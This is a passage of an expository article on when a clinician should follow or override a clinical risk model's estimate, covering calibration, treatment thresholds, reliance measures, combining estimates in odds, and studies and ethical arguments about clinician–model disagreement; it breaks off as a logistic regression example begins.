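# When a Clinical Model's Explanation Should Change or Confirm a Clinician's Judgement

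## When do clinicians want a model to explain itself?

A clinical risk model is a computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers build these models to warn when patients are getting worse, to rank people arriving at an emergency department, and to help surgeons choose between operations. A doctor or nurse who sees the estimate often already has a view of the patient, and sometimes the estimate conflicts with it. The clinician can then follow the model or override it, which means acting on their own judgement instead.

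Many developers supply an explanation to help with that choice. An explanation, broadly, is anything that appears with a prediction to show why the model made it, such as a list of the measurements that influenced it most. Developers hope that clinicians who see one will accept more of the right predictions and override more of the wrong ones. Researchers have often tested this by measuring average accuracy, which cannot settle the question.

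### Risk estimates and treatment thresholds

A risk model uses facts about one patient to produce one number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples in which that number is a probability between 0 and 100%. The first is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It uses demographic, clinical and laboratory measurements to predict whether a patient having surgery for an obstructed colon will need a permanent stoma. The second is a deep neural network that reads an electrocardiogram with a normal rhythm and estimates whether the patient has atrial fibrillation.

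A model is calibrated when its estimates match observed frequencies, so that of the patients to whom it gives 30%, about 30% have the outcome. A model can rank patients in the right order without being calibrated. ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, ranks well. In a validation study of 894 women, it gave the higher estimate to the woman with cancer in about 91% of pairs in which one woman had a malignant tumour and the other a benign one. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change this figure, because the patients would stay in the same order. But the estimates would then be so low that even a woman at extremely high risk would seem not to need advanced surgery. A clinician weighing one patient's estimate against their own judgement therefore needs the model to be calibrated.

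To act on a predicted risk, the clinician also needs a treatment threshold, the risk above which the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm. Suppose acting helps a patient who has the condition by an amount B, and harms a patient who does not have it by an amount H. At risk p, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H / (B + H). Many recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX. This implies that the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of the same surgery on a benign one, and allows up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

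Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions with clinicians from several countries in which the ADNEX threshold ranged from 5% to 40%. Two surgeons can therefore agree that a woman's risk is 20% and still disagree about the operation. An explanation of the risk estimate would not resolve this, because they disagree about how bad an unnecessary operation is.

### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

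Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to see how they work without a separate explanation. A nurse who adds up a points score from pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure can see which of them added points. Small decision trees are also interpretable.

Other models are too big for anyone to follow a patient's data through every step. One HIV-care project predicts viral failure, the point at which treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. Its model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that jointly produce the prediction, and its developers tried forests of 500 to 1,000 trees. To explain individual predictions, they added LIME, a method that fits a much simpler model to the forest's behaviour around one patient and lists the inputs that mattered most. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation because it comes after training and doesn't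 change the model.

The explanation of a points score is the calculation itself, whereas for a random forest the clinician reads a separate, simplified account of the calculation. That account may or may not be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the prediction. Developers accept this uncertainty largely because they expect flexible models to predict better. Common forms of added explanation are feature attributions, heat maps and written rationales.

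### What clinicians have asked for

In 2019 most of the work on explanation methods came from computer scientists, few of whom had consulted clinicians. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half had finished their residency and half were still in training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and centred on a hypothetical case. In the intensive-care case, an alarm warned of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient when the clinicians had not suspected it. In the emergency case, a model had classified a patient who looked generally well as high-risk.

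The clinicians repeatedly asked to see the variables behind the prediction. They wanted to compare these with their own assessment, "especially in case of a discrepancy", and use them to decide whether to order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. A junior intensive-care doctor said that a bare number would still have some value, but would carry less weight in the decision than one whose meaning was clear. A senior emergency doctor said that an unexplained departure from the current clinical protocol would make the staff nervous. The clinicians also expected to have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and thought the explanation would help them do so.

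Examples of similar past patients, a form of explanation popular among researchers at the time, did not appeal to clinicians under time pressure, though some thought such examples might help with a difficult diagnosis. Clinicians also do not need to see everything a model uses. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which may matter a great deal to the prediction but is not worth highlighting if the next clinical step is the same at every age.

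This evidence is thin because it comes from ten people who already knew something about machine learning and were discussing tools they did not have in front of them. The interviewers had also written a disagreement into both cases, which partly explains its prominence in the answers. One senior clinician offered a contrasting view, remarking that when something is on a computer "the assumption is that somebody had already figured it out". That attitude resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it, even when it is wrong.

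Disagreement also came up as a reason to want an explanation in later interviews, where the researchers had not planted it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype of the HIV tool to 16 staff at a health system in South Carolina, including physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers. One clinician said there would be little reason to click on the explanation if the displayed risk matched their own feeling about the patient. If the tool showed high risk and they would have said moderate or low, they would open the explanation to find out why.

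Others in the same study wanted the explanation whatever the estimate was, to help them decide how to intervene. One said "I need something to intervene on", since the viral load already gave a good enough idea of the risk. This participant imagined a breakdown in which drug use, missed medication and homelessness each accounted for some share of a 67% risk, so that a social worker could start on the housing. A colleague reasoned the same way about a patient who had no means of getting to the clinic. The clinician who would click for an explanation only when they disagreed with the estimate had no interest in exact weights. A large weight on homelessness means that the model relied heavily on that input, but finding the patient a home would not necessarily lower the risk by the same amount.

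The tool was a static mock-up with three made-up patients, and the researchers had set the risk levels by hand, so these are reports of what people expect to do. They fit what Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, heard from 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. Participants thought explanations mattered most for complicated patients and for junior staff who were still learning, and hardly at all for routine matters such as allocating a bed. Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians turn to the explanation mainly when the output differs from what they expected, and that people need it less as they get used to a tool that performs well. One senior doctor said that a plausible explanation for an unexpected alert would force them to reconsider. However, every prediction in the Australian scenarios was correct, so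 reconsidering in response to an alert could only have helped.

Opening the explanation only on disagreement is a sensible way to use scarce time, but it misses cases where clinician and model are both wrong in the same direction. Agreement can also affect a clinician's confidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians planning treatment with AI information on the screen, the most common kind of agreement was confirmation, where the AI output matched an assessment or plan the clinician already had. Several participants came away more confident, which is welcome if the plan was good.

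### Four ways a conflict can end

The interviews establish when clinicians want an explanation, but they cannot establish whether it leads to better decisions. For that, researchers need to count what happens when clinician and model disagree. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this, in which a person decides alone, sees the model's advice, then decides again. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person relied on the model or on themselves.

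If the question has only two possible answers, one party to every remaining conflict is right and the other is wrong. The person either changes their answer or holds to it, which gives four outcomes. Changing to a right prediction and holding out against a wrong one are the good outcomes. Rejecting a right prediction is underreliance, and giving up a right answer for a wrong prediction is overreliance. Two rates summarise the lot:

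- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the model right, the share in which the clinician changes to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first right and the model wrong, the share in which the clinician keeps the right answer.

A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the model's advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

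It is hard to call a probability right or wrong. Suppose a calibrated model gives a woman with an ovarian tumour a 20% risk of cancer. If the threshold for the advanced operation is 10%, she should have it, yet four out of five women with that estimate have a benign tumour. For those four, the advice was wrong judged by outcome but sound given the information available. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a known yes-or-no answer.

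To illustrate the two rates, suppose a group of clinicians disagrees with a model in 60 cases, and the model is right in 40 and wrong in 20. The group works through these cases without the model's explanations, and a comparable group works through the same cases with them.

| Model | Clinician | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes (good) | 30 | 36 |
| Right | Holds (underreliance) | 10 | 4 |
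| Wrong | Holds (good) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Changes (overreliance) | 8 | 12 |
| | **Correct final decisions** | **42** | **44** |

Before seeing any advice, the clinicians were right in 20 of the 60 cases, the ones where the model was wrong. Without explanations, they switch to a correct prediction in 30 cases and to a wrong one in 8, a net gain of 22 correct decisions. With explanations, they switch to a correct prediction in 36 cases and to a wrong one in 12, a net gain of 24. The explanations improve accuracy slightly, but they also lead the clinicians to follow more wrong predictions. Relative AI reliance rises from 75% to 90%, while relative self-reliance falls from 60% to 40%.

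Quite different behaviour could have produced the same 44 correct decisions, and so the same average accuracy. If the clinicians had switched in 31 of the 40 cases and kept their original judgement in 13 of the 20, both rates would have risen a little, and the explanations would have helped in both kinds of case.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model is right more often than not, people who cannot tell its good advice from its bad will still become more accurate by following it more often. The paper's formula can separate this effect from the effect of the clinicians' own judgement in the example. Without explanations, the clinicians follow the model in 38 of the 60 conflicts. Choosing those 38 at random would give about 32.7 correct decisions, and their judgement adds about 9.3. With explanations, they follow it in 48. Choosing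 at random would then give 36 correct decisions, and their judgement adds 8. Following the model more often therefore added 3.3 correct decisions, while choosing less well when to follow it lost 1.3.

Other measures of how well the clinicians chose when to switch give more favourable results. Without explanations, the odds of switching were 4.5 times as high for a right prediction as for a wrong one. With explanations, they were 6 times as high. So the example does not prove that the clinicians got worse at spotting errors, but it does prove that the rise of two correct decisions is not enough to tell whether they did.

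The gain also depends on the model being right more often than the clinicians when the two disagree. If the four rates of switching and holding stay the same, but the model is right in only 20 of the conflicts and wrong in 40, the explanations reduce the clinicians' correct decisions from 39 to 34.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 members of the public to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some people saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the fullest display. People with the fullest display followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often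 (35.4% against 43.8%). This is close to the pattern we would expect if they had simply agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The explanations account for only part of the missed errors. Alone, they lowered the rate of overriding wrong advice from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. The separate verdicts had a clearer effect, lowering the rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. Mishra and colleagues did not ask people for their own judgement first, so these rates include cases in which the person would have agreed with the model anyway.

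In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and half of them saw which words had most influenced the model's prediction. Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that highlighting the words reduced underreliance without making people more gullible. This may be right, but with only about 100 people in each group, the data are also consistent with a fall in self-reliance of about ten points.

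Neither experiment involved clinicians, and pricing a car is very different from treating a child in intensive care. The method still carries over, but it requires somebody to record the clinician's judgement before the estimate appears. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no such step, and that people who commit to a first answer may then cling to it. If the estimate is already on the screen when the doctor opens the chart, a hospital can still count how often staff follow the model and how often they are right, but it cannot work out how often they abandoned a correct judgement because of the model.

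## How far should the disagreement alone move a clinician?

Suppose a clinician examines a patient on a ward where 10% of patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and puts the patient's risk at 5%. The model's estimate is 30%. Treatment is worthwhile above 15%, so the clinician would wait based on their own estimate but treat based on the model's. The disagreement alone may be enough to change the decision, even before the clinician reads the model's explanation.

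### Three answers for one patient

The right answer is the model's 30% if the model already takes account of everything the clinician knows, and the clinician's 5% if the clinician has already used everything the model uses and has also noticed other things.

It is also possible that each has evidence the other lacks. The way to combine their estimates is to work in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

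- The base rate of 10% gives odds of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
- The clinician's 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526.
- The model's 30% gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429.
- Multiplying the clinician's odds by the model's gives 0.0226.
- Dividing by the base-rate odds gives 0.0226 / 0.111 = 0.203.
- Turning this back into a probability gives 0.203 / 1.203, or about 17%.

The division is there because both estimates already include the base rate, and multiplying them counts it twice.

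This calculation assumes that the clinician's and the model's estimates are both calibrated. It also assumes that the clinician's evidence and the model's are independent given the outcome. This means that among patients who later develop sepsis, knowing the clinician's estimate does not help predict the model's, and the same is true among patients who do not.

The answer is therefore 30%, 5% or 17%, depending on how much the evidence overlaps, and the 15% threshold falls within that range. Two clinicians who accept both estimates and the threshold could still disagree about treatment because they disagree about the overlap.

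In practice a clinician and a model usually share some evidence, such as the patient's pulse and temperature. The calculation can allow for this with one change. Instead of dividing by the base-rate odds, divide by the odds that the shared evidence would give on its own. (The rest of the evidence on each side must still be independent, given the outcome and the shared evidence.)

| Risk on the shared evidence alone | Combined risk | Treat? |
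|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | Yes |
| 10% | 17% | Yes |
| 15% | 11% | No |
| 20% | 8% | No |
| 30% | 5% | No |

Suppose the clinician and the model both used the patient's pulse and temperature, which alone would put the risk at 20%. If the clinician still estimates 5%, whatever else they noticed must be very reassuring. The model's other evidence only raised the risk from 20% to 30%, so the combined risk is 8% and the clinician should hold off. If the shared evidence would instead put the risk at 5%, the clinician's other observations have not changed it, while the model's other evidence has raised it to 30%. The decision changes when the shared evidence alone puts the risk at about 11%.

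The combined risk can even fall outside the range from 5% to 30%. If the shared evidence alone implied a risk of 40%, separate evidence would have lowered the clinician's estimate and the model's, and the combined risk would be about 3%.

Calibration matters as much as overlap in the evidence. Hospitals can check a model's calibration against their records, but few clinicians learn how often their "5%" patients develop sepsis. If the true figure is 8% and the evidence is independent, the combined risk rises from 17% to 25%. If the clinician is calibrated but only 20% of the model's "30%" patients develop sepsis, the combined risk under the same assumption falls from 17% to 11%.

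There is some reason to doubt the clinician's estimate in particular. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. Fact-checking is very different from clinical work, and a later section covers how radiologists weigh such advice. But a clinician who made the same mistake would tend to give estimates that are too extreme, such as 5% when 8% is closer to the truth.

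### What physicians know that a score leaves out

Researchers can test whether clinicians have evidence that a model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) did so in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, with 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The physician has to decide whether the bleeding is serious enough to admit the patient, and the Glasgow-Blatchford Score can guide this decision. The score runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

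Alur and colleagues counted a patient as having needed admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or were sent home and then admitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. The table compares the physicians' decisions with three simple rules based on the score.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Of those who needed it, share admitted | Of those who did not, share sent home |
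|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was more accurate than the physicians, who were right only a little over half the time because they admitted nearly everyone. That policy is reasonable when sending home the wrong patient could be fatal.

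To test whether the physicians nevertheless knew something extra, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and imagined swapping the two physicians' decisions. If physicians used only those nine facts, or used other information that had no bearing on the outcome, a swap would be as likely to remove an error as to create one. Among 1,000 such pairs, 956 swaps would have made no difference, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Of the other 44 swaps, 42 would have created an error and 2 would have removed one, a split far too lopsided to be chance.

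Alur and colleagues give the use of blood thinners as an example of the extra information. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them. They may also be missing from the records of a patient who has rarely seen a doctor, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to have an urgent procedure than a similar patient at home, which would make the decision to admit look wise. Alur and colleagues think this matters little here, because a specialist, not the emergency physician, decides on the procedure, and because the records show who came back. The result also applies only to the nine facts in the score. A model that uses the whole medical record might capture much of what these physicians knew.

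In a follow-up on the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted them into seven groups, chosen so that no small decision tree using the score and its inputs could usefully separate the patients within a group. The physicians' decisions still helped predict which patients within a group would do badly. But adding those decisions to the predictions for all patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be chance.

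The physicians' judgement added most in one of the seven groups. They admitted every patient with a predicted risk of 90% or more, so their decisions could not distinguish between those patients. Leaving the choice to physicians only in the group where they added most, and automating the other 86% of decisions, would have cut the admission rate among patients who did not need admission from 77% to 54%. It would have admitted 97.4% of those who did need it, short of the 99% that guidelines recommend. So a clinician's judgement may add useful information about some patients and little about others, even when the same model scores them all.

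A hospital could therefore replace the guess about overlap with a count. If clinicians record their own estimates before seeing the model's, the hospital can find the patients for whom the clinician estimated a risk of about 5% and the model about 30%, and count how many develop sepsis. It would need many such patients. If 17 out of 100 developed sepsis, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%. That rules out both 5% and 30%, but does not show whether the rate is above or below the 15% threshold. The count would also be too low if early treatment prevented sepsis in some of these patients.

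### What a model contains that physicians overlook

The opposite failure, where the physician misses a warning in the record, is harder to prove because when a doctor decides not to test a patient, nobody learns what the test would have found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, using 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital. They trained a model on 16,405 variables, all available at the start of the visit, to predict which patients would have a blocked coronary artery if tested. They used the model to identify groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what happened to those patients rather than assuming the model was right.

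Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. Testing as a whole cost about $90,000 for each year of life saved, which is good value by the usual accounting. But among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost about $1.35 million. Doctors also tested only 38% of patients whose predicted risk was as high as that of the top fifth of those tested.

The doctors did have some good reasons for not testing the other high-risk patients. If the model's predictions were right, testing those patients would have found about ten times as many blockages as the doctors found, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer call implausible. The doctors had seen electrocardiograms, which the model did not use. Adding electrocardiograms to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients whose electrocardiograms were available, including all of the highest-risk patients whom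 doctors had not tested.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for the patients about whom a clinician disagrees with it. The model's 30% for the patient with sepsis is an average over everyone with a similar record, including some who look ill and some who look well. If the clinician sees that this patient looks well, and the model has no information about that, the risk for patients like this one is below 30%.

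Even so, among untested patients whose predicted risk matched that of the top fifth of those tested, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that 8.3% had a major cardiac event, such as a dangerous heart rhythm or death, within 30 days. Widely used decision rules call for considering a test once the risk of such an event reaches 2%.

Among high-risk patients who had neither the full test nor an electrocardiogram, 4.3% had a major event. The doctors may have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. If so, they should at least have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble.

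Chance variation between shifts provides more direct evidence. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and patients do not choose their triage team. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift rather than a low-testing one made no detectable difference to health. For the group at highest predicted risk, it lowered deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This comparison assumes that the shifts were otherwise alike. The data broadly support that assumption, though patients on high-testing shifts had a very slightly higher predicted risk.

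Most of the risk that doctors missed came from many small signs adding up. Among simplified versions of the model, the one that best predicted doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted actual blockages used 224. Doctors weighted the variables they did use roughly correctly, though they overreacted to textbook symptoms such as chest pain. The study shows that a doctor can examine a patient, have information the model lacks, and still underestimate the risk. But no doctor in the study saw the model's estimate, so we don't know how they would have responded to one.

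Together, these studies make both extreme answers for the sepsis patient hard to defend as a general policy. The clinician probably has some evidence that the model lacks, and the model probably uses some that the clinician has passed over. The balance depends on the model. A nine-item score leaves out much more than a model with thousands of inputs, and even the larger model in this case had no electrocardiogram and no view of the patient.

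### Deferring to the better performer

Philosophers and ethicists have proposed simpler rules for handling a conflict. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) review these rules in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* and find them all inadequate. One rule is that the clinician should defer to the model. They trace the strong version to the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who meets her obligations as a knower "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". Bjerring and Busch fear that this would undermine patient-centred medicine. They also accept that a doctor's hard-to-explain know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system.

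Grote and Berens defend a milder version. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, so can't easily tell how much weight to give it. But the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, so they think it would be reasonable for the dermatologist to defer to it.

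For the sepsis patient, deferring to the model means accepting its estimate of 30%. That is correct if the estimate already reflects everything the clinician knows, but a better average record does not establish this. Alur and colleagues give a simple mathematical example in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus random noise. The algorithm is given the exact value of X but not U. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative. With suitable numbers, the algorithm predicts much better than the expert. Yet the expert's forecast still contains information about U that is unavailable to the algorithm, so someone with both forecasts could do better than by following the algorithm alone.

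The bleeding patients are a real example of this. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was more accurate than leaving the decision to the physicians, yet the physicians still knew something that the score left out. So "excuse" seems the wrong word for what know-how gives a doctor. If she has noticed something relevant that the model lacks, she has evidence that its estimate is wrong for this patient.

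Grote and Berens's argument about several experts has some merit, since a model trained on many opinions may avoid one dermatologist's mistakes. But if those experts judged only photographs, the model lacks what a dermatologist learns from touching the skin or asking how long the mark has been there. Deferring to the model makes most sense where the clinician has little information to add, for example when a doctor who has never met the patient reviews the same record the model used.

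Pozzi and colleagues add that claims that machines outperform doctors are often exaggerated, and that a clinician who defers to a model may be unable to give the patient reasons for the treatment. The first objection will weaken if models keep improving, but the second will weaken only if their explanations improve too.

### Leaving it to the clinician to overrule

Official guidance mostly takes the opposite position. The European Union's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for a human to be able to override a medical AI system. This allows a clinician who disagrees with the model to overrule it, but doesn't help them decide when they should. Pozzi and colleagues quote one international guideline that calls for overruling AI predictions "when necessary", and object that this leaves the user to work out when that is. A clinician who rejected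 good advice only because they dislike algorithms could still satisfy the guideline.

If clinicians treated their right to overrule the model as a reason to stand by their first opinion, their estimate for the sepsis patient would stay at 5%. The heart-attack study suggests the harm this could do, although the doctors in it were not overruling anything. Pozzi and colleagues had to look outside medicine for a documented case of someone wrongly overriding a computer. They cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They acknowledge that nobody has documented similar incidents with medical AI, and suggest that this is because few researchers have looked.

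Overruling an AI tool also puts a burden on the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification for skipping the biopsy and reassuring the patient, and if the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers. A doctor in a hurry may find it easier to order the biopsy. The power to overrule is then a weak safeguard, because the doctor has an incentive to accept the tool's output whether or not it is right.

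### Calling a second clinician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise they call the rule of disagreement. The physician goes ahead if an AI system's diagnosis matches their own, but must get a second opinion from another physician if it contradicts theirs.

Their reasoning starts from how doctors settle disagreements with each other. Two physicians can exchange reasons, and each can change the other's mind or find that they need more evidence. A diagnostic system can't take part in such an exchange, and its output stays the same whatever the physician argues. A physician who disagrees with the system can therefore neither confirm its answer nor properly explain why they rejected it, yet they are responsible for the final diagnosis because the machine can't be.

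Kempt and Nagel consider whether an explanation could give the physician reasons, as a colleague would. They discuss LIME, the method from the HIV project that lists the inputs behind a prediction, and accept that such a list comes fairly close to a set of reasons. They object that the physician has to interpret the list and will bring their own assumptions to it. They would treat the list as further evidence, which is less than a colleague's argument.

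Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not allow the physician simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right about responsibility, but the physician should surely be less confident than before, because an excellent diagnostician's disagreement is evidence even when the reasons for it are lost. The odds calculation treats a model's estimate in the same way.

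Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the other half of the rule, which lets the physician go ahead whenever the system agrees. Two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They argue that a physician who must justify a diagnosis the system contradicts must also justify treating the system's agreement as confirmation. A consistent rule would require a second physician in both situations. Using AI would then save the hospital no time, and would probably slow it down.

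Agreement can mislead, but that doesn't make a second opinion as useful when the model and clinician agree as when they conflict. Suppose the model had given the sepsis patient a 5% risk, as the clinician did. If both had used exactly the same evidence, the risk would be 5%. If their evidence were independent, it would be about 2%. Both figures are well below the 15% treatment threshold, so the decision is the same. When one gives 5% and the other 30%, whether to treat depends on how much their evidence overlaps. A hospital with a limited number of second opinions should use most of them for conflicts, but also check some agreements at random to find out how often both are wrong.

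A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't specify how much weight to give the second opinion. Suppose another clinician also estimates the risk at 5%. If they used the same evidence as the first clinician, their estimate adds nothing, and the combined risk is still 17%, provided the model's evidence is independent of theirs. If their evidence were independent of both the first clinician's and the model's, the combined risk would fall to about 9%, and treatment would no longer be worthwhile. Two doctors who examine the same patient on the same afternoon are probably closer to the first situation. A second opinion adds more if the colleague asks new questions or has relevant special knowledge, and if they form a view before hearing the other clinician's and the model's estimates.

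Pozzi and colleagues object on practical grounds that there may be no time to find another doctor in an emergency, and that the other doctor may disagree with both the clinician and the model, leaving three opinions to reconcile.

### Settling what the disagreement is about

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, argue that conflicts between physician and system can have different causes, a distinction the rules so far do not make. They give three breast cancer cases. In the first, which they call a mistake, the physician copied down the wrong treatment history and planned a first course of treatment for a patient who had already had one. The system had the correct history. In the second, which they call a malfunction, the system misread the images and reported late-stage cancer in a woman who felt well. In the third, the physician found no cancer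 and the system found early-stage cancer. Neither had made an obvious error, and the physician could see how the system might have reached its answer. Kempt and colleagues reserve the term "meaningful disagreement" for conflicts like this one.

When a disagreement comes from a mistake or malfunction, the right response is to side with whichever party did not make the error. In the sepsis case, if the model had used another patient's blood results, its 30% would be irrelevant and the answer would go back to 5%. If the clinician had overlooked a result, they would need to revise the 5% before using it. Combining the two estimates makes sense only once the clinician has reasonable grounds to think that neither rests on such an error.

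It is difficult for the clinician to work out which kind of conflict it is while it is still going on. The late-stage diagnosis was easy to recognise as a malfunction because it was so far from how the patient felt. If the system had misread the images slightly and reported an early stage, the error would have looked to the physician just like the meaningful disagreement. Still, some errors are easy to look for. Checking that the model has the right patient and up-to-date results takes a minute or two, and so does rereading the chart for anything the clinician missed.

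Pozzi and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can say how to resolve a disagreement until they know what it is about, and that the usual rules are misguided because they focus on who has the authority to decide. Their example is a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, who comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Clots in the lung can kill, and the standard treatment is blood thinners. But a clot this small may not need treatment, and for this patient blood thinners carry a serious risk of bleeding. Guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, Dr Parker, prefers to give nothing and watch the patient closely.

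The system and Dr Parker could disagree because they have different evidence. The system has the scan and perhaps the patient's record. Dr Parker can also see that the patient is stable, and has heard that the patient had a bad experience with blood thinners and is worried about taking them again. Or they could have the same evidence but differ in how much importance they give parts of it, such as the earlier bleeding. They could also disagree about which harm is more important to avoid. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious, since the system's guards against another clot and Dr Parker's guards against a haemorrhage.

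The odds calculation can help with a disagreement about evidence, but not with one about which harm is worse. The treatment threshold should reflect that second judgement, as it did for the surgeons who agreed on a woman's risk of ovarian cancer but disagreed about the operation. A system that gives only a recommendation combines the risk estimate and the threshold without showing either. Suppose a clinician and a sepsis model both put a patient's risk at 12%, but the developers set the model to recommend treatment above 10%, while the clinician uses 15%. The model recommends treatment and the clinician disagrees, although their risk estimates are the same. If the screen showed the 12% estimate and the 10% threshold separately, the clinician would see that arguing about the patient's symptoms wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

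Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which lies between the two recommendations, as a way to learn from the system without obeying it. This might be the best choice, but not simply because it is in the middle. An intermediate treatment needs its own estimate of benefit and harm, since a short course still carries some risk of bleeding and may protect less well against clots. If the sepsis patient's risk is 17% and treatment is worthwhile above 15%, the clinician should give the treatment in full.

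They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every kind of disagreement, because the causes vary too much and both parties may be wrong, or both partly right. This is a persuasive objection to always deferring, always overruling or always calling a colleague, but a less persuasive one to having any fixed procedure. Their own analysis implies a sensible order of questions: first whether anyone has made a plain error, then whether the two sides differ about the risk or about the harms, and, if about the risk, what evidence each has that the other lacks. A clinician could follow that order every time and still reach a different decision for each patient.

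Pozzi and colleagues also list gathering more evidence among the possible responses, and the sepsis patient shows why this is often the best one. Suppose a quick test detects 73% of patients who will develop sepsis and wrongly flags 18% of those who will not, and that its result is new information to both the clinician and the model. A negative result lowers even the model's 30% to about 12%, and a positive one raises even the clinician's 5% to about 18%. Either result puts all three original answers on the same side of the threshold, so the clinician no longer needs to know how far the evidence overlapped. If there is no such test, or no time for one, the clinician has to judge the overlap, which requires knowing what evidence the model used.

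## What do the common explanation methods say about one prediction?

To judge how much of their own evidence the model also used, the clinician needs to know which inputs produced the 30% prediction and how much each one mattered. For all but the simplest models, the answer depends partly on the explanation method.

### Models that a clinician can read directly

Suppose the sepsis model is a logistic regression with four inputs: age, heart rate, blood lactate (which often rises in severe infection), and whether anyone has already ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because on that scale it can simply add up the effects of the inputs:

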